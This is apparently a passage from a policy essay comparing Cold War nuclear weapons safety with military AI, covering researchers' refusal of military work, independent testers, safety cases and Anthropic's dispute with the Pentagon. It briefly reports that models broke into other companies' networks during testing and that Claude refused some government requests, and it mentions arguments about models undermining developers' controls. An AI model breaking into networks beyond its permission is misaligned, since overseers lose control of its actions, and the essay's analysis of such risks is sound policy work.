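Sandia's success with new weapons supports this kind of persistence. The main objection is that insiders are slow and acquire a stake in the work. The campaign against the old bombs and missiles took 16 years, and Wilson argues that the physicists who opposed particular weapons protected the research that paid them. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a government laboratory, discuss a different objection, that AI may be even harder to inspect than biological research. The treaty banning biological weapons has never had formal inspections, partly because so many private laboratories do research that could serve peaceful or military purposes. Fujimoto and Benz answer that the difficulty of inspecting AI makes the risk more urgent, but this does not show that their research would succeed.

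Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, urge AI researchers to refuse military collaboration where they can. In their view, even military-funded basic research draws people and knowledge into weapons development. They think people have more effect when they refuse together. Google employees slowed their company's move into military work, they write, and Microsoft employees helped force theirs to reduce its ties with the Israeli military. They also recognize that refusing is less risky for a tenured professor than for a foreign student.

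The usual objection to refusing military work is that the military will buy elsewhere and lose its critics. Palantir and others continued Project Maven after Google left. Public resignation can do more than quiet refusal, as Parnas's did, but he had years of defense work behind him and newspapers willing to print his essays. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also object to the killing itself, so a more accurate weapon would not satisfy them. They suggest that people who cannot avoid military funding look for ways to "sabotage" the work's contribution to military aims. This suggestion would harm researchers whose concern is reliability, because officials who believed that researchers followed it would have a reason to distrust every technical warning.

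Researchers can also help build testing bodies that are independent of both the program and the supplier. Matias wants people in government, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms to have stable jobs testing AI, as others do testing medicines and cars. Such testers have less reason to please a program manager or exaggerate a danger.

Testers depend on others for access and time. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon allowed for its four AI contracts. The Pentagon's own test office reports by law to the Secretary and Congress, but an independent institute without that right could publish excellent tests that no official has to read. Matias admits that a call for independent evaluators is also a request for money.

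### The case for declining

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, also of AI Now, make the most developed case that advice from AI safety researchers can do harm. A reader could conclude from their argument that researchers should decline to advise militaries, though Khlaaf and Myers West do not say so.

Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of risk. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is the job of technologists, from deciding how much of it the public will bear, which in a democracy is the job of elected representatives and regulators. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that governments have never made that decision for AI, so AI companies and safety organizations have made it for them, justifying looser standards by pointing to a race with China and to speculative catastrophes.

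In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies use the term for other things, such as an argument that a model will not try to undermine its developer's controls. They make similar complaints about "red-teaming", which in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. A military official who knows the older meanings may think that the company has done the work those meanings imply, and may approve a system with only "a veneer of safety". Khlaaf and Myers West want the military to keep its established standards, test each system for its specific use, and leave the acceptable level of risk to public deliberation.

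Contracts that The Intercept later obtained somewhat support this argument. In them, the companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting" on their own future models, which Khlaaf called a conflict of interest.

The Cold War record supports the argument about words better than the argument about democracy. Walske, a Pentagon official, set the 1968 limits on nuclear weapon accidents without a vote by any legislature. Established standards also sometimes failed, as the Sergeant York's specifications did.

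Khlaaf and Myers West may also have been too quick to dismiss as speculative the fear that models would act against their developers' intentions. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the developers were responsible because they had assigned the models to carry out cyberattacks and had run them in an insecure environment. She may be right about responsibility, but a military engineer listing the ways a system could do harm would still have to include this kind of behavior.

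Declining also leaves officials with less information about models they will buy anyway. Starr's division suggests a middle course, in which a researcher can measure error rates for a particular use but decline to call the system safe, so that the official who accepts the risk has to sign for it. The researcher would still need the right to publish or record the numbers. Otherwise the official could cite the researcher's involvement as reassurance and leave out the results.

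### When the supplier gives the warning

Officials have a particular reason to distrust a warning from a company that can also withhold its product. In Anthropic's case, they could not easily separate the technical judgment about autonomous weapons from the company's politics or its bargaining position. Reuters reported that Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Those losses are evidence against the warning being a sales tactic, although the company may not have expected so heavy a penalty.

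Officials had some reason to fear losing a tool in the middle of an operation, since Claude had refused some government requests. The appeals court's majority wrote that the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Starr would probably have agreed that the decision belongs to officials. But officials need figures to make it, and often only the supplier has them.

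A supplier that keeps selling has the opposite conflict of interest. It has a reason to leave bad news out of its risk forecasts, and a stronger one now that a competitor has lost so much business.

Companies could reduce both problems by separating their warnings from threats to withhold their products. A supplier could send its error data to government testers who have no power over the contract. It could also set a limit on use that ends when the model passes a test, and promise to support the versions it has already delivered. These terms would have suited Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons but not its ban on mass surveillance, which no test result would lift.

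A company whose product the government wants can also survive a dispute better than an individual can. In the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), Lin wrote that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model in sensitive settings. No agency made a comparable approach to Bradley after firing him.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

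In February 2026 more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and research institutes met to discuss what AI policy can learn from nuclear history. They found the comparison "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The clearest difference between nuclear weapons and military AI is ownership. The government led the development of nuclear weapons and owned the laboratories that found their faults, whereas private companies lead the development of AI and own most of the evidence about its reliability. The military can also change AI suppliers if it dislikes a warning, but it could not replace Sandia with a competitor.

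AI models also change much faster than warheads do. The missile warhead that Cheney took off alert in 1990 was the one Fowler had listed in 1974, so Sandia's evidence remained valid for 16 years. A warning about an AI model may be out of date within months. AI models are also cheaper to repair, since a company can send out new software for far less than the $100,000 per bomb that Peurifoy estimated, but every repair creates a version that nobody has used in the field.

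A language model, unlike a nuclear weapon, can serve many purposes, such as summarizing reports and ranking targets. Participants in the 2026 discussion called such models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. The Federation of American Scientists recommends new tests and a new review before a support tool takes on a more sensitive task. The Patriot's shift from intercepting aircraft to intercepting missiles supports this advice. Militaries also chain models together. If five chained models are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77 percent of the time (0.95^5).

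Nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure in military AI, either. An accidental nuclear detonation is unmistakable, so Walske could set a limit on its probability. When a model summarizes intelligence, officers may disagree about whether leaving out a detail was a failure or good editing. A researcher has to get the user's definition before testing, or the researcher and user will argue about it after the results arrive.

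The pressure to adopt is also stronger. According to Holland & Knight, the Pentagon's 2026 strategy requires officials to track how fast the main AI projects deploy and report the figures every month. An official who delays a project because of a warning will have a worse figure to report. Researchers could ask for the same monthly report to include error counts.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends reporting incidents, testing people and software as a team, and protecting the time leaders have to think in a crisis, all of which the Cold War record supports. In an essay, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, adds that some of the worst nuclear dangers came from misperception and poor communication inside organizations, which technical safeguards alone would not fix.

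Its diagnosis of why warnings fail is weaker. Participants described a translation problem, in which officials do not understand the models and developers do not understand military operations. Better translation would have helped the Patriot crews but not Sandia, because Donald Cotter saw the burned parts himself and was angry rather than confused. The proposed channels for sharing information would neither require a reply to a warning nor protect the person who sent it. The recommendations came from a single meeting that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped organize and fund. The participants did not individually endorse them.

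Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, argued in a second essay that AI could help assess warnings of a missile attack. He thought the risk of a false alarm from AI was probably modest compared with that of the existing, partly automated system, but gave no figures. Poor assessment of sensor data did not cause NORAD's false alerts of 1979 and 1980, and an AI that combined the data would have been one more part of the system that could fail.
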